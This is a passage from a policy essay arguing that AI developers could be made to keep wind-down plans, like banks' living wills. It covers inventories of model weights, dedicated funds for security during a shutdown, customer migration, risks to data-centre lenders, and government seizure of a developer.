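Since 2010 the largest American banking groups have had to write "living wills", plans for how they could fail without a government rescue. In 2016 regulators rejected the plans of five large banks. Wells Fargo's revised plan also fell short, and regulators temporarily barred it from setting up new international banking units or buying certain kinds of subsidiary. Regulators can therefore enforce the requirement before a bank gets into trouble.

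An AI developer's plan could list:

- every copy of its weights, and who controls it;
- which customers could not safely lose the service at short notice, and how long each would need to move;
- who would keep the weights secure, and how the company would delete them if it had to;
- which of its agents can act in other organisations' systems, and how to stop them safely.

The authority could also require Calder to set aside money to carry out the plan. Six months of security staff and chips would cost $165 million, which the company could put in a trust that its other creditors couldn't touch. Owners of American nuclear reactors already set money aside to dismantle them, and British investment firms must hold capital worth at least a quarter of their annual fixed costs, partly so that they can close in an orderly way. This requirement would be easier to set than one for capital against catastrophe,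 because an accountant can estimate the cost of guards and chips. The money would not compensate anyone Calder's model had harmed.

Officials may not use a resolution plan even when one exists. Credit Suisse had one when depositors fled in March 2023, but the Swiss authorities arranged a sale to its rival UBS because they thought carrying out the plan was riskier. An AI developer's inventory of its weights would still be useful if officials didn't use its plan, because a buyer or a temporary manager would need the inventory too.

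### Too big to close

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by October 2025, and investors in the largest developers have hundreds of billions of dollars at stake. An authority's threat to close such a company might not be credible.

The harm to customers depends on how easily they could replace the service. The June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a mild test, because customers could fall back on other models, including Anthropic's older ones. Closing a whole company would be harder on customers, and rivals might lack the computing power to serve hundreds of millions of new users at once. But large developers rent much of their computing, so the cloud companies could rent the same chips to the rivals if the authority allowed a few weeks for the change. A wind-down plan should identify the customers who couldn't move in that time.

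Losses to shareholders are a weaker objection to closure. Continental's customers lost nothing, even though its shareholders lost almost everything. Losses to lenders matter more because they can spread, and some of the companies that supply developers with computing power may have borrowed to build data centres.

As in the Continental calculation, a lender's loss could be much smaller than the amount it lent. Suppose a bank lends $10 billion, the full value of a data centre, and the only tenant then closes. If a new tenant paid 70% of the old rent and the building's value fell in proportion, the bank could lose about $3 billion. The loss would be much larger if the closure frightened investors away from the whole industry, because new tenants would then be scarce.

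Size doesn't protect a developer from a determined government. A large company may be safe from an agency that lacks the president's support but still be exposed to a president who dislikes it. The Center for American Progress notes that the Defense Department has been fighting in court since February 2026 to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

An authority could also take a developer away from its owners without closing it, as the FDIC did with Continental. This threat would be more credible than closure because customers would keep the service, and owners would have just as much to lose. But the FDIC could find experienced bankers to run Continental, while a government that seized a frontier developer would depend on the company's own researchers, who could resign. The government would also control one of the world's most capable AI systems, which many people would fear more than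 the misconduct that led to the seizure.
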